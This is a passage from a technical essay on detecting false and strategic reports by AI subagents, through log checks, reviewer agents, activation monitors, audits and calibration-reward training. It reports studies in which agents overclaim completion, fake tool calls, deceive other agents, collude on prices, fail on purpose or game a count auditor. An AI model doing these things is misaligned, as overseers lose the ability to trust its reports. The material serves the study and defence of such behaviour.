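Running existing tests takes machine time and only a few tokens for the output. Writing good tests can take much longer, and the orchestrator can't leave all of them to B, because B will build its own misunderstandings into them. Here, the three oldest files give amounts in dollars, while the others give them in cents. B's script copied every number unchanged, so a $40 order from 2016 now appears as 40 cents. The totals still match because the test adds up the numbers without converting them to the same unit.

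Invented work can also easily pass simple tests. The documents that agents made up in Guo and colleagues' study would pass a test that checks for a file with the right name. The log would show that the agent had written the file itself instead of downloading it, so tests can't replace the log comparison.

### Asking a reviewer to find faults

A reviewer can look for mistakes that nobody thought to write a test for. The orchestrator starts a fresh subagent, gives it the task, the script and the three files B never opened, and tells it to find what is wrong. The reviewer compares a few orders before and after the conversion and notices that the value of the 2016 order has dropped to 40 cents.

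Reading samples of the three files, their converted versions and the script might add 8,000 tokens to the reviewer's context, and resending them at each step would use more. The orchestrator kept only 20,000 of the job's 200,000 tokens in reserve, which isn't enough to have every part reviewed from scratch. The log comparison saved tokens by showing the reviewer where to look.

Reviewers are not very reliable. Those that Cuadron and Gupta tested did little better than chance, and some rejected a lot of correct code. The orchestrator should therefore ask the reviewer for an example that a program can confirm, such as one order whose amount has changed, before it sends the work back. A reviewer's failure to find a problem is only weak evidence that the work is correct.

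### Reading the model's internal activity

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs of a false report. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a large set of numbers, and a simple statistical model can learn which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany false claims. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, built a monitor of this kind for three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

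They collected 3,210 runs on Guo and colleagues' obstructed tasks and on similar tasks with working tools. In 940 of these runs, the agent falsely reported that it had completed the task. At each step, the monitor reads one layer's activations at the last token of the model's input. While the agent is still working, the monitor can calculate the risk of a false report from the activations at the first step, two or three recent steps and the current step.

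The table compares its AUROC with that of DeepSeek-V3.2 for separating false reports from honest ones. DeepSeek is a language model that judged the same runs from the outside, and it also saw the task and the files.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reads the report | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek also reads the last 30% of the log | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
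| DeepSeek also reads the whole log | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| MCAIR | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

An orchestrator that can't run MCAIR can still use the middle rows. An outside reviewer does better with part of the log than with the report alone, but reading the rest of the log adds little.

MCAIR's F1 score was between 0.79 and 0.80. F1 combines the share of false reports that a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If both shares were 79%, MCAIR would raise an alarm on about 9% of honest reports. That rate is tolerable when 29% of reports are false, as in Xu and colleagues' data, but if only 5% were false, about two thirds of the alarms would be mistaken.

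Xu and colleagues also used the alarms to correct reports. When the risk went above 0.5, the software prompted the agent to compare its claims with its own record and revise them. With a neutral prompt, this cut Qwen3-8B's rate of false reports from 74% to 16%. Asking the model to be honest, without the monitor, cut the rate to 33%, and combining the two cut it to 10%.

The monitor needs little computation, but someone first has to label about a thousand runs for each model, and more for new kinds of work. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, so if B runs on a commercial model, only the provider could use the monitor. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy would carry over to ordinary work. All the false reports came from obstructed tasks, while many of the honest ones came from tasks with working tools, so the monitor may partly be detecting broken tools.

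Even a perfect monitor of this kind would not have found the error in the order amounts. B didn't know that the oldest files used dollars, so its internal activity would contain no sign of the mistake. The monitor might have flagged B's claim to have checked all 12 files, but the log comparison had already shown that claim to be false and took almost no effort.

### Whether orchestrators check

These steps help only if the orchestrator carries them out and acts on the results. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 did so without specific instructions. It divided the payments service among six subagents, then checked every serious problem they reported against the code. Its final report included all four planted defects. The subagents skipped no files in this run, but checking the problems they reported would not have revealed it if they had.

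Other orchestrators ignore evidence they already have. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each orchestrator four subagents, one of which had a harmful goal, and collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of model and agent software. The orchestrator followed the harmful advice in 72% of cases on average when another subagent contradicted it. When the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%.

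The orchestrators also relied on labels. In some tasks, a label showed whether a subagent belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. Swapping these labels without changing the models nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful response. Of the three defenses Mao and colleagues tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently. Telling the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only if the software passed on enough evidence to check.

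This was a security test with a deliberately harmful subagent, so the rates don't apply to honest subagents that make mistakes. Still, hiding the author's name from whoever judges a report takes little effort. The orchestrator can keep its records of how well each model performs, because a separate program can use them to assign work.

Checks can also fail because each agent leaves them to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both.

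On average across five models, programs written by single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than programs written by teams. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix the problem after noticing it. When the researchers adjusted for these three differences, the gap shrank to 4 points. The pattern was weaker in a second task, recommending news articles. The study measured unsafe results, not false reports, but it shows how a job can fail even if every report is true, because each programmer can accurately report that its own part is finished while nobody tests the whole program.

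Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any file. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but an orchestrator can easily copy the arrangement. In the online-shop job, A is responsible for the checkout code and B for the order records, so neither has to place a test order through the new checkout and look it up among the converted records. The orchestrator should assign that test to one subagent and let it fix whatever fails.

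## Telling mistakes from strategic misreporting

The checks described so far can show that a report is wrong, but not why. If subagent A forecasts 90,000 tokens for the checkout code and uses 126,000, the error could come from ignorance, a habit left by training or an attempt to win the work with a low number. An orchestrator can learn more by changing what the agent stands to gain from its report, because a strategic agent changes its report when the stakes change, unlike one that is only mistaken.

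### Varying the stakes

To run this test, the orchestrator gives the same tasks to many fresh copies of the subagent and asks each for a cost forecast. A program randomly chooses what to tell each copy about how the orchestrator will use the forecast. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

| What the forecast decides | A mistaken agent's forecast | A strategic agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the budget and assignment are already fixed | Its usual forecast | Its usual forecast |
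| The agent's token budget | The same | Higher |
| Who gets the task, with the lowest forecast winning | The same | Lower |

The two stakes reward opposite errors. If any mention of consequences made the agent more cautious, its forecasts would rise in both groups. A rise in one group and a fall in the other would be hard to explain except as a response to the particular stakes.

An honest agent could still have good reason to raise its forecast when the forecast sets its budget. If A reads that it must stop at the number it gives, it may switch from its median estimate of 126,000 tokens to its 90% limit of 315,000. The orchestrator should therefore ask every copy for the same quantity, such as the number of tokens it has an even chance of exceeding.

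The orchestrator only compares forecasts with one another, so it doesn't need to know the true cost or wait for anyone to do the work. But if the groups don't differ, it still can't tell ignorance from a trained habit. It could also miss a habit that began as strategy, because an agent whose training always rewarded low forecasts may keep giving them even when told that nothing depends on them.

### How many tasks the test needs

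Forecasts vary so much between tasks that a small experiment could easily miss a real shift. Suppose the logarithms of an agent's forecasts have a standard deviation *s* of 0.5, so that about two thirds of the forecasts are within a factor of 1.65 of the typical one. The orchestrator wants to detect a 20% increase, which on the logarithmic scale is a difference *d* of ln 1.2, or 0.182. The number of tasks it needs in each group is:

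*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a shift that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 118 tasks per group, or 354 forecasts for all three groups. Detecting a 10% shift would take about 430 tasks per group, and a 50% shift would take 24.

The test needs far fewer tasks if every group gets the same ones, because the orchestrator can compare two forecasts of the same task. If the logarithms of the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.32, and 24 tasks are enough to detect a 20% shift. Each forecast has to come from a separate copy, since a copy that remembered its first answer might repeat it.

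### Games in which a false report pays

Arghal et al. and Zhou et al. both ran versions of this test on statements of confidence and found that models state more confidence when doing so benefits them. Tests of other kinds of report are less conclusive.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had two simulated drones explore a grid. In each round, a coordinator picked four cells and gave their values to the first drone, which passed them on to the second. The second drone chose a cell using only those reports, and the first then chose from the remaining three. One run began like this:

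| True value of the cell | Value the first drone reported | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | First drone |
| 1 | 2 | Second drone |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| −1 | −1 | Nobody |

Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports (56%) were false. The rate in individual runs ranged from 37.5% to 75%. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, as one would expect from an agent trying to keep the best cell for itself.

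The agents had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own second. In the run above, the first drone got a cell worth 2 in every round and the second got one worth 1. The team scored 12, the highest total possible, and would have scored the same if the second drone had taken the better cells. The false reports therefore raised one drone's score without lowering the team's. The experiment shows that a model will deceive another agent when its prompt gives it a private goal that deception serves, but not that a subagent without such a goal would do the same.

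The study also had no comparison group in which a false report gained nothing, so some of the 72 false reports could be mistakes. Letting the first drone choose before the second would create such a group, because the first drone could then take the best cell without lying.

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues more closely resembles a budget request. Five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied each one by (20 / total)². When everyone requests 4, everyone gets 4. If one agent then requests 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each gets only 2.

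The researchers varied the agents' goals with three prompts. One put the agent's own results first, one put staying within the server's limit first, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The server lost the most capacity under the prompt that put the agent's own results first, but agents exceeded the limit under all three. Their large requests weren't necessarily false, because more computing power improved every agent's results and no agent had a fixed need to report. The experiment changed the agents' goals and kept the effect of a request the same, while the varied-stakes test does the reverse.

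In their procurement experiment, a supplier that knew its own cost negotiated with a purchaser that didn't. When the supplier also knew the most the purchaser would pay, it captured up to 68% of the gap between that price and its cost. The experiment measured prices, though, so it doesn't show whether the supplier lied about its cost.

An agent can also respond to stakes in a way that hurts it, as some did in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*. An orchestrator should therefore look for reports that shift in either direction, since an agent trying to gain by misreporting may shift its report the wrong way.

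None of these experiments involved subagents doing real delegated work. An orchestrator would have to run the test on its own tasks, with its usual instructions, to find out whether its subagents misreport for gain.

### Changing what the model believes

All of these tests state the stakes in the prompt, where a model may not believe them or may recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that noticed the test, including one that reasoned it should side with users because graders would reward that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, accepts that experiments of this kind can sometimes detect the behavior but argues that they can't measure it reliably. A subagent whose forecasts don't change with the stakes may be honest or may have guessed that it was being tested.

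Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They wrote a description of a world in which graders reward one style of programming and users prefer the opposite. Another model expanded this into thousands of memos, news articles and other documents, and the researchers trained one copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their measure is the difference in how often the copies use a given style:

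gap = (rate when graders prefer the style and users don't) − (rate when users prefer it and graders don't)

A model that follows graders has a large positive gap, and a model that follows users has a negative one. The documents describe what each group prefers but not how AI models behave, so they give the model no AI behavior to imitate.

The opposing preferences are necessary because a model can infer one group's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law favored a certain style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would support the law. Without an opposing preference, this would look like obedience to the law.

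To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward graders. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome an existing bias toward graders. They also tested an open model that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. Its average gap in favor of graders was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

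The intermediate versions of o3 described earlier broke a promise much more often if they believed graders rewarded finishing the task. They showed the same pattern on a second test of honesty, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report. Beliefs about graders changed the late version's behavior much more than the early version's.

A developer could adapt the method to cost forecasts by teaching one copy of the model that graders reward low forecasts and users want high ones, and teaching another copy the reverse. This requires training the model, so an orchestrator that uses a commercial model would depend on the provider to do it. A small gap between the two copies' forecasts would also be hard to interpret, because the models in the study didn't always recall during a task what they had learned from the documents.

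### Making false reports unprofitable

If a subagent does misreport for gain, the orchestrator can use audits to make honesty the better choice. An audit is a full check of a sample of reports against evidence. Misreporting doesn't pay if:

audit rate × detection rate × penalty > gain from misreporting

Suppose a false completion report earns the subagent an extra 0.2 points. The orchestrator audits 5% of reports, and an audit has an 80% chance of catching a false one. A false report has a 4% chance of being penalized, so the penalty must exceed 0.2 / 0.04, or 5 points, for false reports to lower the subagent's expected score. That is 25 times the gain. If the orchestrator can deduct at most 1 point, it must audit more than 25% of reports.

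Audits deter misreporting less if they sometimes flag honest reports, because an honest agent then risks the penalty too. Suppose an audit flags 80% of misreports and 10% of honest reports. Misreporting then raises the chance that an audit leads to a penalty by only 70 percentage points. If 5% of reports are audited and misreporting gains the agent 0.2 points, the penalty has to exceed 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.70), or about 5.7 points, to deter it.

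The orchestrator can also reduce what a subagent gains by misreporting. Zhou and colleagues build on a 2011 result by Craig Boutilier, who showed how to pay an expert whose forecast influences a decision that affects the expert. The payment cancels out what the expert gains or loses from the decision, and a separate score rewards accuracy. Similarly, an orchestrator can remove the benefit of exaggerating to win a task by giving the subagent the same score whether or not it wins.

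It makes sense to audit most often where an agent could gain the most by misreporting. With a penalty of 5, a report that could gain the agent 0.4 points needs an audit rate above 10%, while one that could gain it 0.02 points needs only 0.5%. The possible gain also depends on how scarce the resource is. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) simulates a planner that hands out a limited resource and believes every request. The planner loses the most when the resource is moderately scarce. When it is very scarce, even an agent that exaggerates can't get much more.

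A penalty, like the points in the Soviet scheme, works only on a subagent that is disposed to respond to it. The subagent must also expect audits. A model that acts on its beliefs about graders might be easy to deter, but it might also misreport whenever it believes nobody is checking. The orchestrator should therefore audit reports at random, so that subagents can't predict which ones will be checked.

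Audits can't deter mistakes. A subagent that wrongly believes it read every file will make the same claim whatever the penalty. Audits also work poorly for single forecasts of success, because one outcome can't prove a forecast dishonest.

### Watching a stream of reports

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is meant to be used once. If an orchestrator repeats it after every report to check for bias, each check is another chance for a false alarm, so the overall rate rises well above 5%. Sequential tests avoid this increase by accounting for the repeated checks.

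Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed one to catch providers that divide text into extra tokens to inflate the bill. For each answer, an auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally use to write that text. The difference between the reported count and this estimate is *E*. The auditor starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it after each report:

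new score = old score × (1 + *λE*)

Here *λ* is a weight the auditor sets in advance. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero, so the score doesn't tend to rise. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, plays fair games and can't go into debt. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every report, accuse the provider if it passes 20, and still have no more than a 5% chance of ever accusing an honest provider.

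For one model, the researchers set *λ* at 0.07. If every report contained two extra tokens, the score would grow by 14% each time and pass 20 after 23 reports. Real differences vary from report to report, but the test detected simulated dishonest providers within about 70 reports, even when they added only one to three tokens to each answer. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of an honest provider for each of three models. The auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which a commercial provider may not grant. However, the auditor can also apply the test to old bills that customers have saved.

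The choice of weight matters because the score multiplies evidence instead of adding it. Hoque and colleagues got past a running test of counts by adding 10,000 tokens to every tenth count and subtracting 41 from the others. With a weight *λ* of 0.02, each undercount multiplies the score by 0.18 and each overcount by 201. Nine undercounts and one overcount therefore cut the score to less than a ten-thousandth of its previous value, even though they add a net 9,631 tokens. With a *λ* of 0.001, the same ten reports would multiply the score by about 7.5. An auditor could guard against this by averaging the scores from several weights, which keeps the same limit on false alarms.

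An alarm means that the counts are too high on average, but a software bug could cause this as well as fraud. To test for strategy, the orchestrator can combine the sequential test with varied stakes. For each task, it gets one forecast from a copy of the subagent whose budget depends on the forecast and another from a copy with nothing at stake. It multiplies the score by 1.4 if the first forecast is higher and by 0.6 if it is lower, and ignores ties. If the stakes make no difference, both results are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. If the stakes raise forecasts by 20%, as in the paired example above, the first forecast will be higher about 72% of the time and the score will pass 20 after roughly 30 tasks. The orchestrator can collect these pairs during ordinary work and stop once it has enough evidence.

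### Comparing agents with one another

The orchestrator can also ask several agents about the same task and look more closely at any that disagree with the rest. If two agents forecast 80,000 tokens and a third asks for 150,000, the third may be padding its request, or it may have opened a file that the others missed. The orchestrator should ask for its reasons before cutting the request.

Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues checked how often their three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed, counting any forecast above 50% as a prediction of success. Before attempting the tasks, the models agreed on 87% of the 100 tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were right. The models were overconfident, so they mostly agreed in predicting success, and most attempts failed.

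When told to look for bugs in finished work, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those agreements were right. Part of the improvement may come from seeing the finished code, which the models didn't have for their earlier forecasts.

Agents may also agree because they gain from the same false report. In a market game run by Huang and colleagues, three agents sold identical goods that cost 10 to make, and the cheapest seller won each sale. The agents could message one another, and no prompt told them to cooperate. In 4 of 15 runs, their prices rose over time or stayed high. In one of those runs, all three wrote about avoiding price wars and charged 15 from the first round, so a buyer that compared their prices would have found nothing unusual.

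Shared errors matter less when the orchestrator compares two copies of one model that differ only in what they stand to gain. If one copy overlooks an old module in the checkout code, the other will probably overlook it too, so the mistake largely cancels out when the orchestrator subtracts one forecast from the other, while any effect of the stakes remains.

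## Training subagents to report accurately

Penalties can deter false reports only from an agent that responds to them, but training can change what an agent tends to report. An orchestrator that uses commercial models has to accept the provider's training, while a developer who trains an open model can choose the rewards. A badly chosen reward can produce the errors that the orchestrator later has to catch.

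### How an agent learns to look finished

Reinforcement learning for agents often gives one score to a whole run. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model attempts the same task several times. Training then adjusts the model toward the attempts that scored above the group's average and away from the others. Every step of an attempt, including the sentences of the final report, gets the same credit.

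Suppose a developer trains subagent B to convert order files, using a grader that reads only the final report and gives 1 point if the work seems complete. In eight attempts, B converts everything four times. Twice it skips some files but reports that it converted them all, and the grader gives it the point. Twice it skips files and reports that it did. The average score is 0.75, so each false report scores 0.25 above average, the same as each finished job, and each accurate report of skipped files scores 0.75 below. Training makes B more likely to finish, but also more likely to report that it finished when it didn't.

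A grader that catches some false claims reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If it catches 40% of them, a false claim still earns 0.6 points on average, while an admission earns nothing. B has no reason to admit a gap as long as a false claim that the grader catches scores at least as well as an admission.

Smyth and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the overclaiming they measured. Their other explanation, which applies even if the grader makes no mistakes, is that the training tasks may all be easy. The model then always does the work it reports, so a model that aims to do the work and one that aims to report it done behave the same in training. They behave differently only later, when a task is long or tedious and claiming to have done it is still easy. A stricter grader would help in the first case, but in the second the developer would also need harder training tasks.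 Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Smyth and colleagues also separate what a grader can see from how finely it assigns credit. A grader can read the full log of a run and still return a single score. Access to the log matters for detecting overclaiming because a convincing report can't prove that the work took place. But an agent that expects a grader to read its log has a reason to tamper with the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident, documented by the evaluation organization METR, in which agents were trying to game a test's scoring. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

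### Rewarding an admission of failure

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its o3 model sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken or said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI explains that models can learn to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows doubt, because attempts that look successful earn a high reward. It mentions deceptive text in the pretraining data as another possible source.

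To train GPT-5 Thinking, the successor to o3, OpenAI created tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were programming tasks that were too large to finish or needed network access the agent didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool, made it return errors, or removed something the request depended on, such as an image. The grader doesn't have to check the work, because the developer already knows that a claim of success is false.

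The table shows how often each model's response was deceptive in three tests.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

All three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of them and o3 declined 44%. OpenAI also ran a monitor over the models' reasoning in a sample of conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training may not have caused the whole drop.

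Later models still misreport. OverclaimBench measures whether agents admit to leaving files unread. The three GPT-5.6 models it tested left 219 reviews incomplete and admitted the gap in only 14. In the other 93.6%, they either claimed a complete review (48.4% of the 219) or didn't mention the gap. The reviews were long but could have been finished, and a model can learn to report a broken tool without learning to report that it stopped reading. The figure doesn't show whether the remedy helped, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 without it to compare, but whatever OpenAI did was not enough for this kind of task.

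Other problems have appeared since. OpenAI added two deceptive behaviors found in GPT-5.1 Thinking to its tests of later models. One was asking users for unnecessary confirmations. In programming tasks, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will work, because a model is under pressure to appear to have finished its work throughout its later training. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training removed misaligned behavior in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent.

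A developer could extend the remedy to tasks that are possible, but would then have to decide how many points to give for admitting failure. If the grader misses 60% of false claims, an admission has to earn more than 0.6 points to be a better choice than a false claim. Finishing the work then earns at most 0.4 points more than admitting failure. An agent with an even chance of finishing gains less than 0.2 points on average by trying, so if training also deducts 0.2 points for the tokens used, the agent scores higher by giving up at the start. If the grader misses only 10% of false claims, 0.15 points for an admission is enough, and the same agent gains about 0.43 points on average by trying, which is more than the deduction. Better checking therefore lets the developer reward honest admissions without encouraging agents to give up early.

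### A reward for being right and knowing it

Forecasts need a different reward, because an agent can't admit in advance to a failure it doesn't foresee. A proper scoring rule is a way to score a probability forecast whose expected value is best when the forecaster states its true belief. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined one with the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives:

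reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one loses *q*². If the model's chance of being correct is *p*, its expected reward is:

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last form shows both properties the developer wants. The loss (*q* − *p*)² depends on the model's stated confidence and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The other term, *p*², grows with the chance of success. A model that fails on purpose and truthfully states a confidence of zero gets a reward of zero, so any honest attempt with some chance of success does better.

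If the reward didn't include a point for a correct answer, a model could increase its expected reward by failing on purpose. Even with the best stated confidence, its expected reward would be −*p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when the outcome is most uncertain and zero when failure is certain. The table gives the expected reward for a model that always states its true chance of being correct. In the last column, the model earns a point for a correct answer, but the forecast error counts double.

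| Chance of success | Forecast accuracy only | RLCR | RLCR with double forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a developer rewarded subagent A only for accurate forecasts, A could forecast a 0% chance of successfully rewriting the checkout code, deliberately break the code and get the highest possible score. If the developer also rewarded success but gave forecast error twice the weight, A would do this only for tasks it had less than a 50% chance of completing. Those are often the tasks where the orchestrator most needs A's best effort.

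The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has a similar problem. It adds ln *q* after a success and ln(1 − *q*) after a failure, so the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. At a 50% chance of success, the expected reward, including the point for a correct answer, is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than failing on purpose.

RLCR's reward measures how useful a forecast is to someone whose threshold for acting on it is unknown to the developer. The orchestrator in the earlier example attempted a task only if its chance of success was above 40%, but others will have different thresholds. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, imagined a user who accepts an answer only if the stated confidence *q* reaches a threshold *t*. If the user accepts the answer, the model scores 1 if it is correct and −1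 if it is wrong. If the user rejects it, the model scores 2*t* − 1. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2*q* − *q*² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward.

Wu and colleagues first told the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer. The model hardly changed its behavior when the threshold changed, and it declined too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Having the model state a number and letting software decide worked better. This approach also suits an orchestrator that wants to apply its own threshold.

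### When the forecast counts for too much

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to fail on purpose. They trained small models on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts. When the reward depended only on forecast accuracy, the share of questions that a three-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly fell to nearly zero on every question set.

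Doubling the weight on forecast error had more varied effects. Accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems but fell to nearly zero on another. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed, the model seemed to give up on questions selectively.

| Questions | Reward for correct answers only | RLCR | RLCR with double forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 63% | 53% |
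| Medium | 43% | 42% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 20% | 10% |

The model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Late in training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. An orchestrator that looked only at calibration would conclude that the model had excellent self-knowledge.

Tan and colleagues give a general test for whether a reward is safe. If an answer with stated confidence *q* earns *f*(*q*) when correct and *g*(*q*) when wrong, reporting confidence honestly is the best choice only if the slopes of *f* and *g* are in the right proportion at every *q*. If, in addition, a correct answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as an equally unconfident wrong one, failing on purpose never increases the reward. RLCR only just passes, because both answers earn zero.

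Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worry in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that this reward makes learning unstable. With zero confidence, a correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, so a model may settle into giving wrong answers with zero confidence during training, although a fully trained model would earn more by trying to answer correctly. The reward also gives little incentive to improve on hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 if only correctness counts. They tried giving the forecast error a third of its weight, which raises that gain to about 0.08. They also tried a reward in which every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. This reward has separate weights for confidence in correct and wrong answers, but the two weights must be equal for the model to earn the most by reporting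 its true chance of success.

Another way to keep a model from failing on purpose is to separate the forecast from the work. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model answers first, and training then treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only the model's stated confidence. The logarithmic score is safe to use here because training never rewards the model for choosing a worse answer. A developer could do the same with a subagent's forecasts by scoring them against runs that other copies of the subagent have already finished.

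### Results with and without tools

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions, some with relevant paragraphs removed. Training for correct answers alone raised accuracy from 40% to 63% but left an average calibration error of 0.37. RLCR reached 62% accuracy with an error of 0.03. It also improved discrimination, which rescaling confidence scores can't do, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for the model trained on correctness alone.

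The gains were smaller on six other sets of questions that the model had not trained on. Calibration error on these sets was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training for correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. Training for correctness alone therefore made the model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions, while RLCR made it more reliable but still far from accurate.

RLCR sometimes reduces accuracy more than these results suggest. The proof applies to the best possible model under the reward, which training may not reach. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared several methods on mathematics. The table shows accuracy and calibration error for two of the models they trained.

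| Training | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Calibration error | Llama-8B accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 59.5% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 52.1% | 0.29 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 56.7% | 0.25 |

RL-ARC asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalizes any difference between the two when the answer is correct, and penalizes confidence in either when the answer is wrong. With these extra penalties, the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence somewhat below its true chance of success. This may partly explain why RL-ARC also did better on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. An orchestrator that uses the stated probabilities in calculations would still need to check them against results.

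Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on factual questions. The model had about the same calibration error as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A small subagent may therefore be able to learn to predict its success about as well as a much larger model, even if it succeeds less often.

In all of these experiments, the model answered questions without tools. Xuan and colleagues trained agents that search for information. They first measured how tools affect a three-billion-parameter model's confidence in its wrong answers. On HotpotQA, average confidence rose from 86% without tools to 97% after the model learned to search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 89% after the model learned to run code. A search nearly always returns something that seems to support the answer, while a program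 can fail visibly.

Rewarding calibration during training cut the search agents' calibration error by up to 68% and improved their AUROC by up to 17%, while their accuracy stayed close to that of agents trained only for correctness. The agents trained on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but the improvement carried over to live web search. However, each task was a single question with a short answer.

Hathidara studied a setting closer to delegated work, in which agents took dozens of actions in simulated households, text adventures and an online shop. At every step, the agent stated its chance of completing the whole task. Live training in the simulated household cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. Estimates from the first three steps improved less at separating eventual successes from failures. Their AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for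 an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format.

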